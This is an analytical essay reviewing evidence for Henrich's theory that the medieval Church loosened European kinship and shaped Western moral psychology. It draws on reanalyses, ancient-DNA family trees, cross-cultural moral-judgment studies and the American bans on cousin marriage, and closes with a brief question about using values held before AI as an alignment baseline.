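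The smaller effect is still in the direction Henrich expected, and its interval just excludes zero. Passmore and Watts describe their tree as coarse and their analysis as a first pass. Kinship may also match the tree closely partly because Schulz and colleagues had used language trees to fill gaps in the index. The reanalysis tests only the Church's effect on families, not the link between kinship and psychology.

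In their first model, without the language tree, a century under the Eastern Church also lowered the index by 0.19 standard deviations, nearly as much as a century under the Western Church. Yet in Schulz and colleagues' comparison of countries, the Eastern Church had no effect on psychology. If the churches changed psychology by loosening kinship, the two should have had similar effects. Schulz and colleagues could reply that cousin marriage, where the two churches differed most, matters more than the other four traits, but that would be a narrower theory than the one their index is designed to test.

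Passmore and Watts also object to how Schulz and colleagues measured countries' exposure to the Church. They say a year counts only if the country had a Christian leader who had implemented the Church's marriage rules. Exposure is then partly a measure of kinship law, so its correlation with kinship practice is hardly surprising. Leaders may also have been more willing to adopt the rules where families were already loosely organized.

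This leads them to four alternatives to the idea that the Church's rules changed families:

- Families changed first, and the Church's rules reflected the change.
- The rules and the changes in families reinforced each other.
- Some third factor caused both.
- The rules, families and other parts of culture, such as language, all influenced one another.

They think the last is probably closest to the truth. It is also the hardest to test, since almost any pattern would fit it. The first makes a clearer prediction, that families should have loosened before the bishops acted.

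### Henrich's reply

Henrich denies proposing a one-way process, since he thinks markets and towns later weakened kinship too. His position is therefore closer to the second alternative than it appears in Passmore and Watts's diagram, but he still disagrees about what came first.

He also complains that they attacked the weakest evidence, which he had warned readers not to rely on, and ignored the rest. In his view, the regional comparison within Europe is probably the best test. The objection about kinship law largely doesn't apply to it, because it counts bishoprics regardless of which marriage laws the local ruler had passed. Bishops could still have settled first where family ties were looser, which would be a version of the first alternative. *Kin Networks and Institutional Development* (Schulz, 2022) compares how places with and without Church exposure changed over time. That comparison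 is better suited to testing what came first, although the paper mainly concerns democratic institutions rather than moral psychology.

Henrich's other evidence comes partly from Africa, where people living near historical Christian mission sites practice less polygyny today. He also mentions the Mormons, who adopted polygyny in nineteenth-century America because their prophet, Joseph Smith, announced that God had commanded it. The Mormon case is good evidence that religious leaders can cause social change as well as follow it, but it doesn't show that medieval bishops were as influential as Smith, whose followers had chosen to join him.

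Henrich agrees that related nations are a real statistical problem and says there is no accepted solution. He and his colleagues had compared countries only within continents and had used a correction for distance that Timothy Conley published in 1999. Henrich calls such corrections far from foolproof, and in simulations, Conley and Kelly found that Conley's method still produced too many false positives when neighboring places were very similar.

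The regional comparison is also vulnerable to this problem. Its main estimates allow for similarity among people within a region but treat the 440 regions as independent. Conley and Kelly warn against using many small groups in this way, because neighboring groups also resemble each other. The margins of error are therefore probably too narrow, though the expected signs appeared so consistently across models that I would be surprised if the regional pattern were only noise. The comparison of immigrants' children has a similar weakness. It includes 14,000 people, but Church exposure varies only with the mother's country of origin, so the number of useful observations is much closer to the number of countries.

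Henrich's best argument is that controlling for language can remove part of the Church's effect, because languages and the Church often spread over the same territory. The Roman Church arrived in Kent, and the English later conquered Wales, Scotland and Ireland, where they spread their language and their church together. Much of Latin Europe got its languages from the Roman Empire, whose territory the Church then inherited. If the Church changed families in these places, speakers of related languages are alike partly because of the Church, so we would expect a smaller estimate after controlling for language even if Henrich were right.

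We would also expect this if he were wrong and related peoples had inherited their family structures from a common past. The two explanations differ over what families were like before the Church's rules. If the speakers of these languages already lived in small households and rarely married their cousins, 0.06 is closer to the truth than 0.23. If they lived in clans, the adjustment is too large.

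## What ancient DNA and Roman records show about earlier European families

Henrich's theory requires that European families were once quite different. He thinks that before the Church acted, most Europeans lived like other farming peoples, in clans that favored marriage between cousins and allowed successful men several wives. Written records can hardly test this, because Roman sources mostly describe the rich and powerful, as Passmore and Watts point out, and peoples further north left almost no writing. But geneticists can now use DNA from skeletons to tell whether a person's parents were cousins and to build family trees of people buried in the same cemetery.

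### How a skeleton reveals its parents' marriage

People inherit two copies of almost all their DNA, one from each parent. If the parents are related, both may pass on the same stretch of DNA from a shared ancestor. Geneticists call a long stretch where the child's two copies are identical a run of homozygosity.

The child of first cousins has two great-grandparents who belong to both sides of the family. Between them, they had four copies of any stretch of DNA. For one of those copies to reach the child twice, three people in a row have to pass it on along each side, and each does so with a probability of one-half. The share of the child's DNA that should match is therefore

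4 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/16.

When parents are related, their child can inherit the same stretch of DNA from both of them. The expected share of the genome inherited this way is a quarter for the child of a brother and sister, 1/64 for the child of second cousins, and 1/16,384 for the child of sixth cousins. The last share is too small for DNA to show whether anyone obeyed the Church's widest ban, which extended to sixth cousins.

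Longer runs point to a more recent shared ancestor, because each generation reshuffles the DNA and cuts inherited stretches into shorter pieces. Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021), in *Parental relatedness through time revealed by runs of homozygosity in ancient DNA*, looked for close-kin marriages by counting only runs longer than 20 centimorgans. A centimorgan is a length of DNA that the reshuffling has about a 1% chance of cutting in one generation. They flagged anyone whose long runs added up to more than 50 centimorgans. About 88% of first cousins' children would pass that threshold, compared with 20% of second cousins' children and under 1% of the children of more distant cousins.

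Geneticists build a family tree by comparing people's DNA in pairs. A parent and child share one copy of every stretch of DNA, while full siblings share both copies in some places and neither in others. Mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother and the Y chromosome only from the father, so they help show which side of the family a relationship is on. Radiocarbon dates and ages at death help show which of two people was the parent. The tree can also include people whose bones nobody has found, such as the mother of two half-brothers.

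### Two villages on the Roman frontier

*Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* (Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues, 2026) reports 258 new genomes, most of them from southern Germany. Its findings about families come almost entirely from two rural cemeteries, Altheim in Bavaria (112 people) and Büttelborn near the Rhine (40 people).

The first burials at Altheim, from about 414, are of people of northern European ancestry, whose families had probably lived in or near Roman territory for some time. When Roman rule collapsed around 470, people with the mixed ancestry typical of Roman towns and forts joined them, and the two groups began to intermarry at once.

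The evidence that these villagers avoided marrying relatives is strong. Their genomes contain almost no long runs, and husbands and wives shared no long stretches of DNA. Blöcher and colleagues conclude that no couple was related more closely than the sixth degree, which is one step beyond second cousins as geneticists count it. This can't have been easy, since each village had at most about 70 people in a generation. Ringbauer and colleagues calculate that even in a population of 250 with random pairing, about a third of people would pass the threshold for long runs. The villagers must have found many of their spouses elsewhere and avoided relatives when they married within the village.

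The evidence for monogamy is nearly as good. Blöcher and colleagues identified 68 couples who probably had children only with each other, and just five people who had children with more than one partner. All five could have remarried after a death or separation. The sample from Altheim covers only about 38% of the community, so some second families are surely missing. If each second partner had left a single child in the cemetery, the researchers would have found about 38% of such cases, and the five they found would imply about 13 in the whole community, still a small minority. About a quarter of children had lost a parent by the age of ten, so there were many young widows and widowers, yet few of them started a second family.

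The absence of levirate marriage, in which a widow marries her dead husband's brother, is much less certain. Such a marriage appears in a family tree only if the widow had children with both brothers, and just two women in the two cemeteries had children with more than one man. In the Book of Deuteronomy, the custom applies when the dead man left no son, so a widow who followed that rule would often appear in these trees to have married only once.

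Blöcher and colleagues infer nuclear families from where people were buried. At Büttelborn, the graves of a father, a mother and three children form a circle, away from those of an aunt and more distant cousins. At Altheim, close relatives are also buried nearer to each other than to unrelated people. But the researchers acknowledge that these may have been stem families, in which one married child stays with the parents, and the Kinship Intensity Index would count those as extended households. Two-thirds of ten-year-olds at Altheim had a living grandparent, but the graves don't show whether that grandparent lived in the same house or elsewhere in the village.

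The evidence on descent is similarly ambiguous. Family lines that continued in the two villages did so through a son in 29 cases and through a daughter in 11. One Büttelborn family buried five generations of its men close together, as a lineage might. Blöcher and colleagues conclude that the variety of Y chromosomes rules out strict male descent, and that the villagers either traced descent through both sides of the family or loosely favored the male side.

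Another difficulty, which Anthropology News raises about such research generally, is that cemetery DNA identifies genetic relatives but not kin by adoption or custom. An adopted son would appear unrelated to the family he was buried with. If a clan included people who only believed they shared an ancestor, DNA might not reveal the clan at all.

### Clans that avoided marrying cousins

The Avars, mounted warriors from the steppe, conquered the plains of present-day Hungary in 567 and 568. In *Network of large pedigrees reveals social practices of Avar communities*, Gnecchi-Ruscone, Rácz and colleagues (2024) sampled four Avar cemeteries almost completely and obtained DNA from 424 people, including some who lived before the Avars came. At Rákóczifalva, the largest cemetery, they reconstructed a single family tree of 146 people over nine generations. The tree covers some of the same years as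 the German villages, but the Avar families were very different from the German ones.

| | Altheim and Büttelborn | Rákóczifalva |
|---|---|---|
| People sampled | 152 | 276 |
| Couples known to be related | None | One, in the sixth degree |
| People with children by more than one partner | 5 | 22 |
| Probable levirate unions | 0 | 5 |
| Lines continued through daughters | 11 of 40 | Almost none |

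Nearly every father at Rákóczifalva descended from one of the founding men, while almost every mother came from elsewhere. Daughters left when they grew up. Some men had children with three or four women, and the women's ages suggest that a few of these men had several wives at once. When a man died, his brother, son or nephew sometimes had children with his widow. Rákóczifalva therefore had most of the features that Henrich associates with intensive kinship.

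Yet the Avars avoided marrying relatives at least as strictly as the Bavarian villagers did. None of them had long runs of homozygosity, and there was no sign that even second cousins married. Gnecchi-Ruscone and colleagues link this to a rule known from other steppe peoples, who allowed marriage within the male line only after five to nine generations. A community can follow such a rule only if it remembers its ancestors, which strong lineages help it do.

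So the most secure finding from Altheim, that people didn't marry their cousins, is weak evidence about whether they had clans. Neither avoiding cousin marriage nor rarely having a second partner is distinctively Christian. Besides the Avars, Blöcher and colleagues mention Iron Age Britons who avoided marrying close relatives, including a community in southwest England organized around its women. The only community in their comparison where second partners were rarer than at Altheim lived in Neolithic France, thousands of years before Christianity.

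The Avar evidence partly supports Henrich, because it suggests that a ruling culture can reshape families. *Ancient DNA reveals reproductive barrier despite shared Avar-period culture* is a study of two neighboring cemeteries near Vienna. According to its abstract, one community still had mostly East Asian ancestry 200 years after the Avar conquest, while the other had local European ancestry. They hardly intermarried, yet both had lineages of related men, wives from outside and levirate unions. The Europeans may have adopted their rulers' customs, or they may already have had similar ones. Nobody can tell which without family trees from before the Avars arrived.

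### Cousin marriage in Rome, Crete and elsewhere

Ringbauer and colleagues applied their test to 1,785 people who lived within the past 45,000 years. Only 54 of them, or 3.0%, passed the threshold for long runs. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the test detected only 60% of first cousins' children, no more than about 5% of the people sampled would have had parents who were first cousins. The sample isn't random, since it depends on where archaeologists have dug and whose bones survived, but it covers most inhabited regions. Among 1,941 people alive today, 9.1% passed the threshold, three times the share in the ancient sample.

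In some places cousin marriage seems to have become common fairly recently. In the Levant, 2 of 28 people from the Copper Age to the Middle Ages had long runs, compared with 30 of 102 people today. In what is now Pakistan, 1 of 99 ancient people had them, compared with about a third of people in five of the six present-day groups tested.

The genetic results weaken one reason for thinking that early European families were tightly knit. The Kinship Intensity Index describes societies around 1900, most of which had some marriage between relatives. If cousin marriage spread late in several regions, the fact that farmers elsewhere practiced it in 1900 doesn't show that European farmers did in the year 300. The genetic results don't contradict the ethnographic ones, because a custom can be permitted, or even preferred, without being common. But they do mean that a society's preference for cousin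 marriage is poor evidence of how common it was.

The evidence from Rome is mixed. In 1984, the historians Brent Shaw and Richard Saller argued against Jack Goody that cousin marriage was already rare in the pre-Christian Roman West. Marriages between the children of two brothers are easy to spot in Roman records because both spouses inherited the same family name. Passmore and Watts accept that such marriages were rare among aristocrats before 300, but they don't find this very informative, because marriage between the children of two brothers or two sisters is rare almost everywhere outside Arabic societies and is the custom in only 4.5% of the societies in the Ethnographic Atlas. Marriage between the children of a brother and a sister is harder to trace in Roman records. Aristocrats also had a reason to marry outside the family that peasants lacked, since a rising family could gain a lot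 from an alliance with an established one.

DNA from Rome is weak evidence against Shaw and Saller's conclusion. In Ringbauer and colleagues' survey, the only archaeological group with more than two people above the threshold was from Republican Rome, where 3 of 11 passed it. With so few people sampled, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 61%, so we would need DNA from more Romans before rejecting their conclusion.

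Relatives married in the Bronze Age Aegean. Skourtanioti, Ringbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Ancient DNA reveals admixture history and endogamy in the prehistoric Aegean*, analyzed 27 people from Hagios Charalambos, a burial cave in the mountains of Crete. About half were children of close relatives, most likely first cousins. When the researchers added 61 people from elsewhere in the region, the share was about 30%. They found few of the short runs of matching DNA from both parents that a tiny population would produce, so people seem to have married relatives by choice. One possible motive was to keep land together, particularly olive groves, which tie a family to one place. The custom was not universal, and the researchers saw no sign of it in the port of Chania.

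*Reconstructing genetic histories and social organisation in Neolithic and Bronze Age Croatia* also reports marriage between first cousins in a much earlier farming community. Some Europeans therefore married their cousins in prehistory, but the Cretan cave dates from about two thousand years before the first church councils, so it provides little evidence about the families the bishops encountered.

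### Old custom, Roman law or Christian teaching

Blöcher and colleagues think the families at Altheim and Büttelborn continued late Roman practice. Roman law let daughters inherit alongside sons in some circumstances, a right that grew stronger over the centuries. By late antiquity, Romans increasingly traced their family traditions through both parents. Lifelong monogamy was already an ideal before Christianity, and Blöcher and colleagues think the Church reinforced it by discouraging widows from remarrying. If they are right, an eighth-century Bavarian law code that bans incest and levirate marriage recorded rules that villagers had already followed for two hundred years.

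In a University of Fribourg press release, the historian Steffen Patzold, who co-wrote the study, says the findings show how long Roman norms outlasted Roman rule. Nature Asia's press release attributes the emphasis on nuclear families and lifelong monogamy to the rise of Christianity. The DNA can't show which explanation is right, because these villagers lived after the Church had emerged. By around 550, when Altheim was at its largest, emperors and bishops had been banning cousin marriage on and off for more than a century, and some graves in the region had contained Christian symbols for half a century. Christian influence was presumably weaker before 470, but fewer than 20 of the people in the Altheim family trees were alive at any one time then.

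The Carolingian laws of the eighth century and the eleventh-century ban on marrying sixth cousins came too late to have created these families. Schulz and colleagues begin counting a region's exposure to bishops in 550, when the villagers at Altheim were already marrying outside their families and staying with one partner. If the Church was responsible for this pattern, it must have produced it through its earliest and least organized efforts. That is possible, but the bishop of Vienne was complaining in the 510s that people in his own region ignored the rules. Farmers on a collapsing frontier are unlikely to have obeyed more promptly, unless they were already doing most of what the rules required.

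How far this applies beyond the frontier is unclear. Discover Magazine describes another 2026 study, of 314 people buried between the third and sixth centuries in Pannonia, a Roman province around present-day western Hungary. There, certain family groups held power across several connected communities, which sounds more like the kin-based politics Henrich has in mind. He also describes clans in Ireland and Friesland, in places that, like most of northern Europe, were never Roman. Nothing from Altheim suggests that those clans did not exist.

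Henrich and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply to Blöcher and colleagues, but an argument about Italy in Henrich's 2022 answer to Passmore and Watts also applies here. Northern Italy belonged to the Carolingian Empire and so, he says, was fully subject to the Church's marriage rules. Southern Italy and Sicily had other rulers, and cousin marriage was much more common there in the twentieth century. The south had been Roman for as long as most of the north, so if Roman custom had been enough to keep cousins from marrying, the two regions should have had similar rates of cousin marriage.

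He also cites Schulz's analysis of languages with different words for different kinds of cousins, a distinction societies often make when only some cousins are acceptable spouses. Each century under the Church lowers the chance that a population speaks such a language by 7 to 9 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than it would otherwise be because related languages are not independent cases, and Altheim suggests that families may change well before their vocabulary does.

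Henrich's point about Italy fits the history of the Levant, which was also Roman and where cousin marriage is much more common now than it seems to have been in antiquity. Families that avoid marrying relatives don't necessarily keep avoiding it. Perhaps the Church's main effect in the former Roman provinces was to stop kinship from becoming more intensive, while further north it broke up existing clans. Schulz and colleagues' correlations would look much the same whether the Church prevented intensive kinship or broke it up, because they compare places after centuries of exposure to the Church. So the Church could have influenced Western psychology without transforming the Western family, at least where Rome had ruled.

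Researchers could test this in cemeteries outside the old empire, especially in regions such as Saxony, Ireland and Scandinavia, where the dates of conversion are known. If Henrich is right about these regions, family trees from before the conversion should look somewhat like those of the Avars, with lines of related men, and widows who stayed in the family. Later ones should look more like those from Altheim. The absence of cousin marriage would not by itself prove him wrong, since the Avars had clans without it.

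## Kinship and moral judgment beyond the medieval Church

Kinship may still shape how people judge each other even if the Church did little to break up clans in the former Roman provinces. Schulz and colleagues found a hint of this among immigrants' children, whose mothers' kinship background mattered even where the Western Church had little history. More direct evidence comes from places such as Fijian villages and Tanzanian foraging camps, and from families that have changed in the last two centuries.

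### Taking the wrong bag

In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) asked whether people who live among close-knit kin give less weight to intent when they judge an act. In one of their stories, a man takes someone else's bag, either to steal it or because he thinks it is his own.

The researchers reanalyzed the judgments of 321 people in ten societies, including Los Angeles, a community in rural Ukraine, the Hadza of Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea and villagers on Yasawa in Fiji. Participants heard stories about someone taking another person's bag, hitting someone in the face, putting insecticide in the community's water or eating a forbidden food. The act was deliberate in some versions and accidental in others. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved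 and how much it would hurt the actor's reputation, and the researchers combined these ratings into one severity score. To measure kinship, for each society they asked an anthropologist who knew it well, but was unaware of the hypothesis, about customs such as cousin marriage and clan ownership of land. Three coders turned the answers into a score much like the Kinship Intensity Index.

In a society with average kinship intensity, people judged the thief 0.94 standard deviations more harshly than the man who made a mistake. This gap shrank as kinship became more intensive:

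gap = 0.94 − 0.53*k*,

where *k* is the number of standard deviations by which a society's kinship intensity exceeds the average. The predicted gap is 1.47 in a society one standard deviation below the average and 0.41 in a society one above it. Most of the change comes from how people judge the mistake. For each standard deviation of kinship intensity, judgments of the man who took the wrong bag by accident become 0.37 harsher, while judgments of the thief become 0.16 milder.

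The table gives the predicted gap between deliberate and accidental versions of each story, in standard deviations of severity.

| Story | Kinship one SD below average | Average kinship | Kinship one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a bag | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Hitting someone | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Poisoning the water | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Eating a forbidden food | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

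The change in the last row could be due to chance. People in societies with loose kinship judged the forbidden food leniently whether or not the eater knew what it was. Where kinship was more intensive, people also gave less weight to excuses such as self-defense and necessity, though only 147 people in nine societies heard those stories.

### Why a clan might ignore intentions

Curtin and colleagues suggest that people in kin-intensive societies may gain little from working out what others are thinking. If everyone in a village depends on the same relatives, a man's ties predict his behavior well. Even a man who wants to steal probably won't if his uncles are watching. Someone choosing a business partner in Los Angeles has more reason to consider the person's character because there are fewer such clues.

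Ignoring intentions may also keep the peace. When a man from one clan kills a man from another, both clans may agree about who died but not about whether it was an accident, and there may be no neutral party to decide. They can avoid that argument by agreeing that only the death counts. Among the Suku of the Congo, a killer's side owed two slaves whether or not the killing was deliberate.

Curtin and colleagues searched descriptions of 146 societies to find out how common such rules were, but found enough information on only 38. Of these, 16 clearly held people responsible for harm regardless of intent, 10 did so partly and 12 did not. The odds of having such a rule were 40% higher for each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity, but the uncertainty interval ran from 34% lower to more than three times as high. The search shows that these rules were widespread, but it provides almost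 no evidence that kinship explains them.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the story experiment, which covered only ten societies. In Los Angeles, the gap between judgments of deliberate and accidental harm across all four stories was 1.35 standard deviations. On Yasawa it was only 0.08, but among the Sursurunga, who also have very intensive kinship, it was 0.85. Something besides kinship must explain the difference between those two. The statistical model allows societies to differ in how harsh they are overall, but allows the weight they give to intent to differ only with kinship, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

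Another possible explanation is that many Pacific peoples consider it improper to speculate about what is in someone else's mind. The two societies in the sample with the most intensive kinship are both in the Pacific, so this custom could account for part of the pattern. In a separate study in Fiji, people gave more weight to intentions after researchers prompted them to think about thoughts. They could evidently take intentions into account but did not usually focus on them. This habit resembles preferences in Bowles's broad sense, which include ways of interpreting a situation.

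Schooling is a less likely explanation. Yasawans typically spend nine years in school and the Sursurunga six, while few Hadza or Himba attend for more than two or three. Curtin and colleagues say that the two Pacific groups nevertheless pay less attention to intent than the other two. But they also report that in the original study the Himba, like the Yasawans, judged most deliberate and accidental harms alike, so the Himba are a doubtful example.

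### Loyalty, shame and revenge

In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (working paper 2017, journal article 2019), Enke looked at a wider range of moral traits. He scored societies from 0 for the loosest kinship to 1 for the tightest, using six customs from the Ethnographic Atlas. Five resemble those in the Kinship Intensity Index, and the sixth is whether newlyweds move in with one side's relatives.

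Enke argues that societies with tight and loose kinship need different ways of keeping people honest. Shame before others works well when people deal mostly with relatives, whom they can expect to hear about any wrongdoing, but guilt is more useful when they deal with strangers and often go unobserved. For the same reason, loyalty and revenge should matter more where kinship is tight, and universal principles and a willingness to punish on a stranger's behalf where it is loose.

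He measured moral principles with an online questionnaire, which included questions such as whether people should be loyal to relatives who have done something wrong. He contrasted loyalty and respect for authority with fairness and avoiding harm. For shame and guilt, he counted how often people searched for each word on Google. He compared only countries that share a language, so slight differences in connotation between, for example, an English word and its Spanish equivalent could not produce the result. For punishment, he used survey questions about how willing people were to punish someone who treats them unfairly, and how willing they were to punish someone who treats others unfairly.

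The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the tightest and loosest kinship, with Enke's fullest set of controls. The last column compares people who live in the same country but who were born, or whose parents were born, in places that differ in how tight kinship is.

| Outcome | Between countries | Within one country |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in people in general | −1.04 | −0.16 |
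| Loyalty to one's group | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Loyalty and authority relative to fairness and avoiding harm | 1.09 | 0.35 |
| Searches for "shame" relative to "guilt" | 1.21 | not measured |
| Punishing on others' behalf relative to revenge | −1.35 | −0.29 |

The two columns use different scales. Country averages vary less than individuals do, so the same difference in attitudes looks larger between countries. The right-hand column is better evidence because everyone in each comparison lives under the same laws. Its effects are modest but all in the predicted direction. However, when Enke compared ethnic groups within countries, those with tighter kinship trusted people in general about as much as other groups did. They differed mainly in how much more they trusted people close to them than outsiders.

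The results for shame fill a gap in Enke's later work on folklore, which combined guilt, shame and anger in a single index. University students from 37 countries showed a similar pattern when asked about their own feelings. Those from countries with tighter kinship described shame as more intense and longer-lasting, relative to guilt. Students who feel more shame are not necessarily less honest than those who feel more guilt, but the difference should matter when nobody is looking. For example, a shopkeeper who feels only shame has little reason to return ten dollars to a customer who will never notice the loss.

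Enke describes families, moral values and institutions as having developed together, and does not claim that kinship caused these differences. The questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of universalism, because someone who values fairness highly may mean only fairness among their own people.

### Dividing money between a friend and a stranger

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) addressed this limitation in *Universalism* by asking about strangers directly. They surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between a stranger from their own country and someone closer to them, such as a relative, a friend, a neighbor, or a person of the same religion or ethnic background. In the Dictator Game, a low offer may mean that the player is selfish or that he cares little about people outside his circle. In this survey, respondents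 couldn't keep any of the money, so selfishness could not affect their answers.

About 26% of people always split the money equally, while 17% gave strangers no more than a fifth of it. The average share for strangers ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. People in countries with tighter kinship, past or present, gave strangers markedly less. This supports Enke's earlier finding with a much more direct measure.

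In the survey, however, rich Western countries were not unusually universalist, and people in richer countries generally gave strangers slightly less than people in poorer ones. This contradicts the part of the usual story in which looser families made the West exceptional in how it treats strangers. Westerners may stand out for honesty and trust in dealings with strangers but not for how they would divide a gift. Or kinship may have the effect Henrich describes, while something else in rich countries offsets it.

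The results for cities fit poorly with the theory that buying and selling widen people's sympathies. In Western Europe, the United States and Australia, educated city dwellers were more universalist than other people, but elsewhere they were less universalist than others. City dwellers in poorer countries surely buy more of their food than farmers do, so the theory would predict that they are more universalist.

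The survey used hypothetical money, and an equal split is an easy answer to give. Cappelen and colleagues found that in both rich and poor countries, people who gave strangers more were also more likely to say they had recently helped one. This gives some support to the survey's measure, although both the giving and the helping are self-reported.

In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchene criticize the earlier American survey on which the 2025 survey is closely based. They argue that Americans may give more to a compatriot than to a foreigner because they want both to benefit equally from the money, not because they care more about the compatriot. This could affect a further question in the 2025 survey, which asked people to choose between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world, but it is much less of a problem when both recipients live in the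 same country.

Universalism can also change within a lifetime. People who had lived under democracy for longer were more universalist than their age and nationality would predict, and migrants from more democratic countries were more universalist than other migrants in the same place. So inherited family customs can be only part of the explanation.

### Who punishes on whose behalf

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, studied ethnographers' descriptions of how people punished offenders, rather than survey answers about what people would do. The descriptions covered 60 mostly nonindustrial societies, one from each of 60 regions, which makes it less likely that related peoples are counted as separate evidence. At least two coders read each of 3,961 passages and noted whether the victim or someone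 else punished the offender. If someone else did, they noted whether that person acted for a relative, for a friend or ally, or for the community.

Punishment by someone other than the victim appeared in 37% of passages, and punishment by the victim in only 3%. These figures don't measure how often each occurred in daily life. The researchers searched for passages indexed under topics such as sanctions and the execution of justice, and ethnographers are more likely to record a public trial than retaliation by the victim in private. But the passages show that people punished on others' behalf in societies without courts. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for example, the whole camp might ridicule or shun an offender.

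Relatives often acted as a group. Among the Saramaka of Suriname, a husband whose wife had committed adultery could turn to her lineage. It might let him and his kinsmen beat the other man, or it might help him get a payment. Some lineages preferred beatings, some preferred payments and some did nothing.

Garfield and colleagues preregistered 15 predictions. The results supported one clearly and two moderately. For three more, the results were in the predicted direction but not statistically convincing. The other nine predictions failed. The table covers the main predictions. "Differentiation" means specialized occupations and political offices. Each change is for one standard deviation of a social measure, with the others held constant, and brackets show 90% intervals.

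| Prediction | Estimated change in the odds | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive kinship, more punishment on behalf of kin | +30% (−3% to +73%) | Moderately |
| More intensive kinship, more punishment by victims | −2% (−16% to +16%) | No |
| More intensive kinship, less punishment by third parties overall | +4% (−10% to +19%) | No |
| More differentiation, less punishment by victims | −27% (−43% to −7%) | Yes |
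| More differentiation, more punishment for the community | +20% (−3% to +52%) | Moderately |
| Larger communities, more punishment for the community | −2% (−16% to +16%) | No |
| More intensive food production, more punishment for friends and allies | −49% (−68% to −17%) | No, the reverse |

Kinship theory did best on its most obvious prediction, that clans avenge their members. Its prediction about revenge by victims failed, which fits poorly with Enke's survey results. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict. Garfield and colleagues count a man who punishes his brother's killer as a third party, though many people would call his act revenge. But Enke's theory also implies that people should punish less often on the community's behalf where kinship is intensive, and Garfield and colleagues found no sign of that either. Attitudes in modern countries may be a poor guide to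 who enforced the rules in villages a century ago.

The theory that social scale changes punishment did somewhat better, but scale mattered mostly through specialized roles and offices. Larger communities had more punishment on the community's behalf, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for those roles and offices. In the economic games of 2010, people in larger communities were more willing to punish at their own expense. The ethnographic passages can't overturn that result because they contain little information about what punishers gave up. They do suggest that, outside the games, large societies may rely more on officials than on indignant bystanders.

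### When markets loosen families

All these comparisons take a society's kinship as given, but kinship responds to how people make a living. In Enke's data, it was almost 30% tighter among people who practiced simple farming than among foragers, but looser among those who farmed intensively than among simple farmers. One reason may be that farmers need relatives nearby to bring in the harvest and defend the fields. Henrich accepts that trade and towns later weakened European families, but he argues that the Church acted first.

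In a 2020 study of rural Poland, the anthropologist Heidi Colleran found that women in settings more integrated into the market had a smaller share of relatives in their social networks. Poland became Christian under the Western Church in the tenth century, so centuries of exposure to the Church can hardly explain differences among Polish women today. The result suggests that markets can loosen kinship without a new marriage rule, even long after the Church's rules took effect.

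The Polish evidence doesn't establish that markets came first in medieval Europe, or even in every Polish family, since a woman with few relatives nearby may be freer to take a job in town. Kin ties can also be strong where formal kinship is loose. Polish families have no clans, so an index based on clans and cousin marriage would miss the difference between a woman who confides in her sisters and one who confides in her colleagues.

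A simple model shows why it is so hard to tell which force came first. Let *k* be the strength of kin ties and *m* the extent of market trade, and suppose that each weakens the other:

*k* = *a* − *m*/2 and *m* = *c* − *k*/2.

Here *a* stands for everything else that holds families together, such as marriage law, and *c* for everything else that encourages trade, such as roads. If a new law lowers *a* by 1, kin ties weaken by 4/3 and trade grows by 2/3. If a new road raises *c* by 1, trade grows by 4/3 and kin ties weaken by 2/3. In both cases, an observer a century later will find weaker kin ties and more trade.

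The same difficulty affects claims about morality. Enke lists kinship and market exposure as two separate influences on universalism, but if each affects the other, a correlation between loose kinship and universalism will include some of the effect of markets. Holding market exposure constant would remove that effect, but also any effect that kinship has by encouraging trade. To separate the two influences, researchers need a change in one that clearly was not caused by the other.

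### American bans on cousin marriage

Many American states banned marriage between first cousins from the mid-nineteenth century onward. The economists Arkadev Ghosh, Sam Il Myoung Hwang and Munir Squires used these bans to study what happens when the law loosens kinship ties. Few marriage records identify couples as cousins, so the economists estimated the rate of cousin marriage from surnames. Of the four kinds of first cousin, only those whose fathers are brothers usually share a surname. If the share of marriages between people with the same surname is one percentage point higher than expected by chance, then about 4% of all marriages are probably between first cousins, assuming all four kinds marry equally often.

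After states banned cousin marriage, people from families in which it was common moved from farms to towns and gradually took better-paid jobs. They also spread out over more places and occupations. Ghosh, Hwang and Squires attribute this mainly to weaker family ties, not to the health of the children. Because the states imposed the bans, and the effects appeared among people born at the right time to be affected, this is much better causal evidence than a comparison of countries. It also supports one step in Henrich's causal chain, from marriage rules to people leaving home and working among strangers.

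But it is not evidence that the bans changed anyone's values. Suppose a young man would have married his cousin and farmed next to his uncle. Because of the ban, he marries someone else, and with less reason to stay, he takes a factory job in the city, where wages are higher. His income rises, but he may still send money home, hire his brothers when he becomes a foreman, and lie in court to protect his cousin. Like the shopkeeper who moves to the airport, he may behave differently without becoming less loyal to his family.

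His values might change later, through years of working with strangers, or his children might grow up with different ones. Income and migration records can't show whether either happened. The bans also led more people to live in institutions for the old, the sick and the poor, which suggests that relatives were giving less help. The relatives may have felt less obliged to take in an aging aunt, or they may have felt just as obliged but lived too far away to help.

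## Whether values held before AI can count as uninfluenced

Much of the evidence on markets and kinship doesn't prove causation, but it leaves little reason to think that anyone's moral psychology formed independently of institutions. This is a problem for the idea of keeping AI systems in line with human values by using the values people held before AI affected them as a baseline. Developers usually have people compare a system's answers and then train it to give the kind they prefer. If the system also changes what people prefer, it could end up serving values that it helped to create. Using earlier values as the baseline is meant to prevent this.

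The baseline could be used to set the values AI systems should act on, or only to measure how far AI has moved people. The second use needs much less defending because it doesn't assume that the old values were good. Similarly, a doctor who weighs a patient before a treatment can measure its effect without believing that the old weight was healthy.

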